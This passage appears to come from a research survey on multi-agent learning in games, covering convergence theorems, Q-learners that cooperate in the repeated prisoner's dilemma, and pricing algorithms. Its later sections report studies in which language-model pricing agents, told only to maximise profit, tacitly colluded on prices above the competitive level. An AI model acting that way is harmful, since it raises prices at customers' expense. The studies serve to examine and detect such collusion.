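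The exact counterexample relies on ties between rewards, which any amount of sharing breaks. At every s from 1/2 up to but not including 1, only (1, 1) and (2, 2) remain equilibria without randomisation, and both are strict. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria. It holds for all games sufficiently close to this one, so it survives very small amounts of sharing, but it assumes that the rule also does not move at any approximate equilibrium. Numerical results in an earlier version of the paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), support this result for tolerances up to 0.09.

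The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Agents that keep jumping to random strategies will eventually reach an approximate equilibrium and can stop there, although this can take exponentially long. Milionis and colleagues also show that convergent rules exist for nondegenerate games, which lack such coincidental ties and include almost all games. Under one such rule, agents move straight towards a chosen equilibrium, but someone must compute that equilibrium first.

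Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, reinterpret the theorem, showing that its proof needs both the degenerate game and the strong definition of convergence. If convergence only requires every path to end at some equilibrium, the straight-line rule works even in the degenerate game. They argue that the real obstacle is the amount of computation a single step requires.

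For the straight-line rule, they prove this by showing that one step reveals a line that contains an equilibrium. An efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium on such a line, so if the step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too. This would mean that P = PPAD, where P is the class of problems with efficient algorithms and PPAD is a class whose hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ.

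The second family of rules divides the strategy space into regions and moves toward a different equilibrium in each. An efficient version could be used to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard. Biggar and colleagues also prove that no convergent rule can have a step and a measure of progress that are both efficiently computable, unless two other complexity classes are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

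It remains a conjecture that, in general, if some rule with easily computed steps converges in every game, then P = PPAD. This is hard to prove because such a rule could still take exponentially many steps, so it wouldn't directly give a fast way to find equilibria. Biggar and colleagues show that the usual strategy of querying the rule as a black box is unlikely to resolve the conjecture, because a convergent rule can be built so that its answers to any manageable number of queries reveal nothing about where it will converge.

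Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose replacing equilibrium with a prediction based on the learning rule. Their prediction is the chain recurrent set, which contains the strategies to which the learners can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. This set can describe cycles, but it may predict very little. In matching pennies, small nudges can move the agents from any circle to any other, so the set includes all the circles.

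### How common the failures are

These theorems prove that learning can fail in some games, but not that such games are common. This limitation matters most for the exact impossibility theorem, which needs a degenerate game, and for the no-regret algorithms that play dominated actions, which their designers chose for that purpose. It matters less for the theorem about uncoupled rules. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the failure occurs within any neighbourhood of their example, however small, so it does not depend on an exact coincidence of rewards. The linear-quadratic searches give some direct evidence of how often learning fails. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude from them that non-convergence may be common, but their results range from 0% to 25%, depending strongly on the kind of game.

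For the smallest games, we can calculate how often there is no equilibrium without randomisation. Suppose two agents have two actions each, and all eight rewards are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Each agent's best response to each of its partner's actions is equally likely to be either action, which gives 16 equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles like the one in matching pennies, so one game in eight has no such equilibrium, and therefore no strict equilibrium to attract learners. This proportion falls quickly as the agents share more of their rewards.

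| Self-interest s | Games with no strict equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 (full sharing) | 0% |

Larger games are less favourable, because without sharing the proportion rises towards about 37% as the number of actions grows. Even a game with a strict equilibrium can have a cycle of best responses that traps learners away from it. Milionis and colleagues cite research in which such cycles predicted non-convergence for six learning rules.

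However, designers do not choose games for AI agents at random. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken all have strict equilibria at almost every level of sharing, so their single-round versions have equilibria that the standard learners can settle at.

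## Simulations of simple learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Simulated Q-learners often cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when they share no rewards and cannot remember what their partner did. This is unexpected because mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the single-round game, so learning agents should settle there easily.

### Investing in a shared pool

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) simulates two Q-learners, Alice and Bob. In each round, each has 2 dollars and chooses whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally, regardless of who invested. The rewards at g = 1.8 are as follows.

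| | Partner invests | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Keep** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Investing is cooperation and keeping the money is defection. Defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 2 − g, which is 0.2 at g = 1.8, and reduces its partner's payoff by g. If each agent kept a share s of its own reward and gave the rest to its partner, defecting would change an agent's reward by s(2 − g) − (1 − s)g = 2s − g. Cooperation would therefore be dominant when s is below the self-interest level s* = g/2. At g = 1.8, s* is 0.9, so each agent would have to give away more than a tenth of its reward.

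The agents in the study share nothing, and each has one estimate for investing and one for keeping. After each round, an agent updates only the estimate for the action it took. The learning rate is 0.05 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The exploration rate ε is 0.1, so an agent takes its less favoured action in 5% of rounds. All estimates start above 2g/(1 − γ), the return from cooperating forever.

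In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents defected most of the time only when g was low. At higher values, they favoured cooperation for most of the last 20,000 rounds, with short, irregular spells of defection. These spells cannot be punishments, because the agents have no record of past actions.

### Spontaneous coupling

The size of the updates explains this behaviour. At g = 1.8, permanent cooperation returns 36 and permanent defection returns 20. If all the estimates are near 35.1, one round changes the estimate for the chosen action by the amounts in the next table.

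| | Partner invests | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | +0.0045 | −0.0855 |
| **Keep** | +0.0145 | −0.0755 |

As expected, keeping does better than investing by 0.01 in both columns. But the agents sample the columns in different proportions for the two actions.

While both agents favour investing, each agent's estimate for investing barely changes, because many small gains offset the occasional loss when the partner explores. Each agent also tries keeping in about one round in 20. Its partner is nearly always investing then, so the estimate for keeping rises slowly until, for one agent, it exceeds the estimate for investing.

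Suppose this happens to Alice. She starts keeping her money, and Bob's estimate for investing drops by 0.0855 a round until he switches too. Once both keep, each round lowers their estimates for keeping by 0.0755, which cancels about five successful experiments. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for it hardly change and still reflect the earlier rounds when both invested. Investing therefore soon looks better again, and both agents return to it at nearly the same time, before either learns much about investing alone.

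Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's rewards depend on both agents' actions. In the long run, an agent's estimate for an action matches the average reward it received from that action. The agent errs by using this average to predict what would happen if it alone changed its action. Investing earned high rewards because the partner was usually investing too, not because one agent's investment causes the other's.

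### How much exploration prevents coupling

To analyse the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps become ever smaller and more frequent. The randomness then averages out, and the estimates follow a deterministic path. If both agents start with identical estimates, cooperation can persist from some starting points when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

When ε is at or above this threshold, learners that start out identical always end up defecting. The threshold is about 0.095 at g = 1.1 and exactly 2/3 at g = 1.8. Researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less, so ordinary exploration would not prevent coupling at g = 1.8.

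The formula has a simple interpretation. Let M be the probability that two agents who favour the same action both take the same action in a given round:

M = (1 − ε/2)² + (ε/2)².

If the pair favours each action half the time, investing earns an average of g + gM and keeping earns an average of 2 + g − gM. Investing therefore has the higher average when gM is greater than 1, which is the same condition as the threshold. Exploration has its effect by making the agents' actions match less often.

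Below the threshold, the agents approach a point where their estimates for the two actions are equal, and they spend part of their time favouring each action. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula gives the following shares of time at ε = 0.1.

| g | Exploration threshold | Time favouring cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | None |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

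Reward sharing makes coupling easier. Repeating the calculation with shared rewards gives a threshold of

1 − √((2s − g)/(g + 2s − 2)).

At g = 1.1, this limit on ε rises from 0.095 without sharing to 0.12 at s = 0.9 and 0.42 at s = 0.6. It reaches 1 at s = 0.55, below which cooperation becomes dominant. Agents with ε = 0.1 can therefore cooperate through coupling if they give away a tenth of their rewards, although they would have to give away 45% to make cooperation rational in a single round.

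The proof depends on the identical starting estimates. Without them, the equations have four variables instead of two, and their solutions can be chaotic. Banchio and Mantegazza report numerical evidence that the chaotic paths stay in a bounded region and have similar averages over time.

### Updating every action equally

Coupling disappears if the agents learn about both actions at the same speed. Suppose that after each round an agent also works out what the other action would have earned against the partner's actual choice, and updates both estimates. Keeping always earns 2 − g more, and the future part of the update is the same for both actions. With a learning rate of 0.05, the lead L of keeping over investing therefore changes to

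0.95L + 0.05(2 − g),

whatever the partner does. The lead converges to 2 − g, which is positive, so the agent learns to defect. At g = 1.8, even if investing starts 10 ahead, keeping overtakes it after 77 rounds.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a broad class of learners with equal updating learns the dominant action in any game that has one, provided every combination of the other agents' actions keeps occurring. They also prove that uneven updating can produce coupling in any prisoner's dilemma, at least for some combinations of learning speeds. Equal updating requires an agent to know what its unused action would have earned, and many learners lack that information.

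### Whether cooperation without memory lasts

The optimistic starting values matter. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) studied memoryless learners that start out slightly favouring defection, with estimates close to the payoff from mutual defection. In its game, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 2.5 while its partner gets −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, no pair escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds at any exploration rate between 0.025 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, 92% escaped at some point, but they cooperated in only 16% of rounds.

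Escaping mutual defection is difficult because an agent that cooperates alone gets a low payoff and makes defection look better to its partner. Both agents have to try cooperating at the same time, and the learning rate has to be high enough for a few such coincidences to change their behavior. But fast learning also makes cooperation break down sooner. Compte notes that in Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous-time limit, a pair that starts badly never escapes.

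Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that agents without memory eventually cooperate a negligible share of the time if they keep exploring but do so sufficiently rarely. Without exploration, a pair can stay at mutual cooperation or mutual defection forever. A series of single exploratory moves, far apart in time, is enough to move a pair from cooperation to defection. But once the agents' estimates have fully adjusted to mutual defection, leaving it takes at least two exploratory moves close together. As the exploration rate ε shrinks, these clusters become far rarer than single exploratory moves, and the share of time spent at mutual defection approaches 100%.

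Xu and Zhao's simulations of the shared-pool game also contradict several of Banchio and Mantegazza's predictions. The theory implies that less exploration produces more cooperation, but when Xu and Zhao reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, with a learning rate of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, cooperation became rarer at values of g up to 1.6. It appeared only from about g = 1.6 upwards, although the theory allows it at almost any g above 1. The theory also predicts that γ has no effect on the rate of cooperation, but lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 at ε = 0.1 substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6. A smaller learning rate should have brought the simulations closer to the theory, but when exploration was rare, it raised the value of g at which cooperation began to about 1.8.

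Xu and Zhao attribute the mismatch to the assumption of identical estimates. In the continuous-time equations, agents that start identical stay identical. Real learners receive different rewards whenever one explores and the other does not, so their estimates diverge, and a large enough difference can lead both to defect. This can take a very long time when the reward for defection is only slightly higher. Some of these simulations ran for a billion rounds or more. Coupling can therefore explain behavior in runs of practical length even if cooperation would eventually collapse.

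### Learners that remember the last round

A Q-learner with one round of memory estimates the value of each action separately for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A strategy without randomisation specifies one action after each outcome, so there are 16 possible strategies. At a resting point of Q-learning, the strategy must be a best response after every outcome, including those that occur only through exploration. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) lists three strategies that can meet this requirement when both agents use the same one.

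| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only one cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

Pavlov is also known as "win-stay, lose-shift". If one agent defects against a Pavlov partner, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

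Tit-for-tat is missing from the list, although it can support cooperation as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If an agent cooperated in the last round, a tit-for-tat partner will cooperate now, whatever the partner did in that round. The agent therefore faces the same choice whether the partner cooperated or defected, but a tit-for-tat player would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. Both moves can be best responses only if the agent is exactly indifferent between them.

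Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from always defecting to Pavlov in self-play, where a single table of estimates controls both agents. The proof assumes that the agents start by defecting and that certain starting estimates are moderately optimistic. In the shared-pool game with g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, permanent defection returns 5 and permanent cooperation returns 9. For this game, the proof requires the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection to start between 5 and 6.5, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation to start between 6.5 and 9.

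Without exploration, the agents then defect repeatedly, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating in the same situation, both cooperate. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Alternating is worth 6.5 when it starts with a round of defection, so the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5. Eventually it drops below the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation, and the agents cooperate in every round. They have reached Pavlov, and the estimate for continuing to cooperate rises towards 9.

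For agents that explore, the theorem guarantees only that they reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy with high probability, if the exploration and learning rates are small enough. The alternating strategy is not an equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee that these agents reach one. In the simulations, lower exploration and learning rates made cooperation more likely. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network, first against a random partner and then against itself, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training iterations.

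Whether Pavlov is an equilibrium of the repeated game depends on g and γ. A defector gains 2 − g at once and loses 2(g − 1) in the next round, when both agents defect instead of cooperating. Pavlov is therefore an equilibrium without exploration if

γ ≥ (2 − g)/(2(g − 1)).

The right-hand side is 1/8 at g = 1.8, so the condition holds easily at γ = 0.6. Below g = 4/3, no discount factor is high enough, because the defector loses less in one round of mutual defection than it gained by defecting. Grim trigger punishes for longer and needs only γ ≥ (2 − g)/g, so it can support cooperation at any g if the agents are patient enough.

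Self-play is a strong assumption because two agents that use the same table always change strategy together, so their estimates cannot drift apart the way Xu and Zhao describe. Bertrand and colleagues call this assumption the major limitation of their analysis. They note that in earlier simulations with separate tables, the agents kept moving between strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

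### Two separate learners with memory

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study agents with separate tables that never stop exploring. These agents do not settle. If the learning rate is small enough, they keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is a best response to some strategy, though not necessarily to the partner's. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure how much time the agents spend in each pair.

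To predict these shares, they compare how firmly the agents prefer the prescribed action in each equilibrium. In the shared-pool game, an agent that always defects prefers defection by a margin of 2 − g. For an agent in a Pavlov pair, the smallest margin is the discounted cost of the next round's punishment minus the immediate gain of 2 − g. Random fluctuations in the estimates can reverse a small margin more easily than a large one. Applied to this game, their formula makes Pavlov more stable than always defecting when

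γ > 2(2 − g)/((1 − ε)(2(g − 1) − εg)).

This discount factor is exactly twice the one needed for Pavlov to be an equilibrium at the same exploration rate. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, Pavlov is an equilibrium when γ is above 0.16, but it is the more stable equilibrium only when γ is above 0.31.

The gap between the two conditions may explain one of Bertrand and colleagues' results. At g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, their agents never learned to cooperate when they took the less favoured action in 20% of rounds. Bertrand and colleagues say that Pavlov is no longer a stable point at that rate. By the conditions above, Pavlov is still an equilibrium, because that requires a γ of only 0.38. But for Pavlov to be more stable than always defecting, γ would have to be 0.76.

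Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of rewards and learning settings, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill most of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the boundary, the agents spent much of their time in rounds where only one of them cooperated, so mutual cooperation did not always take over when mutual defection stopped dominating.

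Grim trigger almost never appeared in these runs. A single accidental defection puts a grim-trigger pair into mutual defection until both agents happen to cooperate at once, whereas a Pavlov pair recovers after one round of mutual defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that always defecting is stable under all conditions, while grim trigger is stable only if γ is neither too low nor too high. The upper limit probably exists because very patient agents would rather keep cooperating after a breakdown, in the hope that the partner's exploration restores cooperation.

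Sharing some of the rewards can help agents cooperate where Pavlov alone would not sustain cooperation. At g = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives a required γ above 1, so agents that keep all their rewards should mostly defect however patient they are. If each gives away 10%, the required γ falls to 0.77. Full sharing removes the dilemma. In *Kant-Q* (2026), separate Q-learners with one round of memory learned to cooperate in a standard prisoner's dilemma when each received the average of the two rewards.

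Other simulations confirm that learners may not cooperate even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered only games in which grim trigger is an equilibrium, and separate learners still defected in many of them. Cooperation depended on how strongly the rewards favoured it over defection, including how much a lone cooperator lost. The boundary between cooperation and defection was the same whether the learners' starting estimates were optimistic or pessimistic. Starting estimates are decisive in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem, but Schaefer's learners kept exploring, which gave them many chances to leave their first strategy. Their cooperation rates also correlated with those of people playing similar games in laboratories, consistently above 0.8.

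The outcome also depends on the learning rule. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents in a population use gradient learning to adjust how likely they are to cooperate after a partner cooperates or defects. Under one condition on the population, every learning step makes every agent more reciprocal, and all of them approach tit-for-tat, which is not a resting point for Q-learners. Under another condition, they all end up defecting. In one comparison, a population whose agents all learned at the same speed was headed for defection, while one with varied speeds moved towards tit-for-tat.

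### Equilibrium or estimation error

These studies describe two kinds of cooperation. Defecting against a partner whose policy is frozen distinguishes them. The rewards below are for a defector at g = 1.8 and leave out exploration. The defector defects once and then follows its own strategy, except against the partner without memory, where it keeps defecting.

| Frozen partner | Defector's rewards | Rewards from cooperating |
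|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, favours cooperation | 3.8, 3.8, 3.8, … | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, … |
| Pavlov | 3.8, 2, 3.6, … | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, … |
| Grim trigger | 3.8, 2, 2, … | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, … |

Defecting against the memoryless partner earns more than cooperating in every round, so that pair's policies are not in equilibrium. The agents cooperate only because they misestimate the reward from changing their own action alone. Better information or equal updating corrects the error and ends the cooperation. Against Pavlov or grim trigger, however, a sufficiently patient agent loses by defecting, so more accurate estimates would still favor cooperation.

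Varying g can also separate the two explanations. At g = 1.2, Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor, but Banchio and Mantegazza's formula still predicts that memoryless learners can favour cooperation 86% of the time. Cooperation at this value cannot come from Pavlov, or from grim trigger if the agents have no memory.

An error can still lead agents to an equilibrium. In Bertrand and colleagues' proof, the agents leave mutual defection only because their starting estimates of cooperation's value are too high. Once they reach the Pavlov strategy, their experience supports it, so they no longer need the error.

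The conclusion about memoryless cooperation also changes if the partner keeps learning. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, a coupled pair earns about 3.5 each per round. If one agent switched permanently to defection, its partner would soon learn to defect too, and the first agent would then earn only about 2.1. Cooperation might therefore be an equilibrium between learning rules even when it is not one between fixed policies.

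Compte examines this possibility by letting each player choose a bias b, so that its agent cooperates whenever its estimate for cooperation plus b exceeds its estimate for defection. In his game, with a learning rate of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, two unbiased agents average 1.16 per round. If one player adopts a bias of 0.04, its average rises to 1.45 and its partner's to 1.56, and mutual cooperation rises from 16% to 50% of rounds. A player therefore gains by making its own agent more cooperative, so ordinary Q-learning is not a best response to itself here. But an ordinary Q-learner exploits a partner whose bias is too strong. Compte finds that the biases players would choose in equilibrium can greatly increase cooperation.

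In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), players choose their agents' exploration rates instead. An agent that keeps exploring eventually learns to exploit a partner that always cooperates. An agent that never explores stops cooperating with a partner that exploits it and does not test later whether the partner has changed, which the paper calls limited forgiveness. If both players choose not to explore, they earn more than they would from mutual defection, and their choices can be an equilibrium. This result depends on allowing an exploration rate of exactly zero. Under Xu and Zhao's theorem, agents without memory that explore at any sufficiently small positive rate defect nearly all the time in the long run.

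## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Businesses already use software that learns how to set prices, so researchers can study some learning agents outside simulations. Each seller's price affects its competitors' sales, but the sellers do not share profits, so s = 1 in the terms used so far. The cooperative outcome maximises the sellers' total profit at their customers' expense.

### A prisoner's dilemma between sellers

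*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated market that later studies have reused. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. In each round, both sellers set their prices at the same time, and each customer buys one of the products or neither. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. The table shows each seller's profit per 100 potential customers at these two prices, with the row seller's profit first.

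| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

Charging the monopoly price of 1.92 is cooperation, and undercutting it is defection. With more prices to choose from, a seller does even better against a rival at 1.92 by charging about 1.66, earning 41.2. If both sellers move from 1.47 to 1.92, they gain 22.9 in total, but their customers lose 38.8.

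Sellers could share profits by owning stakes in each other. If each kept 90% of its own profit and passed on the rest, the one-round equilibrium price would rise from 1.47 to 1.52. It would be 1.62 if each kept 75%, and would reach 1.92 only with full sharing. The price rises gradually with sharing here because a seller can adjust its price in small steps.

### What the Q-learners learned

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learners with no shared profits play this game repeatedly, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, so it had to estimate the value of each price in 225 situations, or 3,375 estimates in total. The agents chose at random at first, then explored less over time. In the main experiment, the exploration rate was 37% after 250,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

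The researchers measured the profit gain, which is 0% at the one-round equilibrium and 100% at monopoly. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment of 1,000 separate sessions, it was 85%. Sellers at a one-round equilibrium would earn that much only if each gave the other about 38% of its profit.

To find out whether the agents were at an equilibrium, the researchers froze each agent's final strategy and calculated the best response to it. In about half of the sessions, both agents were playing a best response along the path of prices they followed. Across all sessions, an agent could have gained only 0.2% on average by changing its strategy, so most pairs were at least close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. The profit gain was almost the same in the sessions where both agents played best responses, so the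 high prices did not depend on the agents' mistakes. But the strategies were very rarely best responses in all 225 situations, including those the agents no longer encountered.

The researchers also forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, then let both agents follow their learned strategies again. When both had been charging 1.78, the other agent responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The punishment is temporary, as with Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, which was also rare among the Q-learners in that game.

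Agents that could not remember past prices had small profit gains, little more than the coarse set of prices alone would produce. The gain also fell to 16% when γ was 0.35, slightly below the level at which grim trigger could support the monopoly price. Spontaneous coupling does not require memory, so it is unlikely to explain much of the main result.

Adding sellers weakened cooperation but did not end it. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, fewer than 10% of sessions ended at an equilibrium, and price cuts were often profitable. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence of equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to discover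 that undercutting is profitable.

### Objections to the simulations

The most obvious objection is that learning takes too long. At a mid-range setting, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. But profits started to rise much earlier, and a company could train its agent in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training would transfer, the researchers paired trained agents with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

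*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that algorithms learn much faster with some built-in knowledge of economics, but that prices then usually converge to the one-round equilibrium. It argues that learning can speed up without such knowledge. Slow learning can also prolong high prices. In Xu and Zhao's pricing games, the time that memoryless Q-learners need to reach the Nash equilibrium grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors.

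The result may also be specific to Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites a study in which enough exploration eliminated the high prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other learning algorithms in every possible pairing, including each against itself. The two sellers in each pairing offered identical products, so the cheaper one won all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairs set prices close to cost, as the one-round equilibrium predicts.

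The clearest exception was the UCB algorithm, which favours prices it has tried less often. Two UCB sellers ended up with prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. They were far more exploitable than any other pair, so their high prices were not an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners still had a profit gain above 77% when their products were perfect substitutes, so identical products cannot fully explain the low prices elsewhere. Three of the seven algorithms learn only from their own profits, so they cannot directly punish a rival's price cut.

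The theory of no-regret learning explains part of this pattern. In Bichler and colleagues' game, in the long run, learners with no swap regret earn at most the profit from pricing one step above cost, but ordinary no-regret learning also permits high prices.

Most simulations also give both sellers the same algorithm. In an experiment in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a Q-learner with a neural network exploited an ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it. A company would have little reason to use an algorithm that rivals could exploit while the algorithm was still learning. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

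### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the long training period because they already have general knowledge when they enter a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or explaining how demand worked. Before setting a price, each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

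The researchers compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. The first set repeated that the agent should protect its profits, while the second pointed out that a lower price usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the second set charged 1.69 on average. Agents with the first set charged substantially more and earned close to monopoly profits.

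The agents' notes rarely mentioned price wars, but more than 90% of the sentences that did were about avoiding them. To test whether such reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while replacing the notes with plans to undercut the rival lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92, so concern about price wars explains only part of the behaviour.

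The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, which Fish and colleagues interpret as consistent with rewards and punishments. But the responses they measured are too weak to make the high prices an equilibrium. An agent given the profit-focused instructions followed a rival's price cut with a cut about a tenth as large in the next round. If the rival's cut were permanent, the estimates imply that the agent's cut would eventually reach about a fifth of its size. Even a perfectly patient seller facing this response would gain by lowering its price whenever both sellers were charging more than about 1.56. The high prices could still be an equilibrium if the agents punished large cuts much more severely than the average cut.

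Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.2, which is 43% of the way from the one-round equilibrium profit to the monopoly profit. Two agents that always charged 1.79 would have earned 32.5 each, so prices must have varied considerably between agents, rounds or runs. The paper also cites follow-up work in which Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models priced above equilibrium, to varying degrees.

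In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that differ from one another. The sellers were agents using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with publicly available weights, and some were told to care only about immediate profit. The table shows how far prices ended up above the one-round equilibrium.

| Sellers | Price above equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
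| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results, except the higher price with three sellers, match what the theory of repeated games predicts. Future punishment does little to deter short-sighted agents, and agents with poor data cannot reliably detect a price cut. Keppo and colleagues found the same broad patterns with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. But the effect of patience seems to depend on how clearly the instructions describe it. When Fish and colleagues only told GPT-4 agents that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, prices did not change.

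How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents kept prices high, even with identical products, if they saw the full price history and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the one-round equilibrium. In further experiments that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. This fits the idea that agents need to see price cuts to punish them, although the results varied widely between runs.

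High-pricing agents could also be exploited. Against one of them, a learning algorithm called coin betting kept its price slightly lower and took 71% of the sellers' combined profit over 300 rounds. The language model kept its high price for about 200 rounds before lowering it. Such a slow response would do little to deter undercutting.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a different form of cooperation. Its agents chose how much of each product to sell and divided the market between them instead of competing in every product.

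### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, the law had required stations to report price changes immediately, which gave the researchers detailed data and let rival stations easily monitor one another.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe the method in a summary with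 the same title.

A station might adopt the software when its manager or local market was already changing, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This share reflects decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

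With this method, adoption raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by about 15%. The increase was much larger for stations with local competitors than for those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should have benefited too if it had merely become better at predicting demand or costs.

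The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Assad's first working paper on these data estimated a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. A later version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), estimated a 38% increase, but it identified adopters using three signs of adoption instead of four and classified 30% of stations as adopters.

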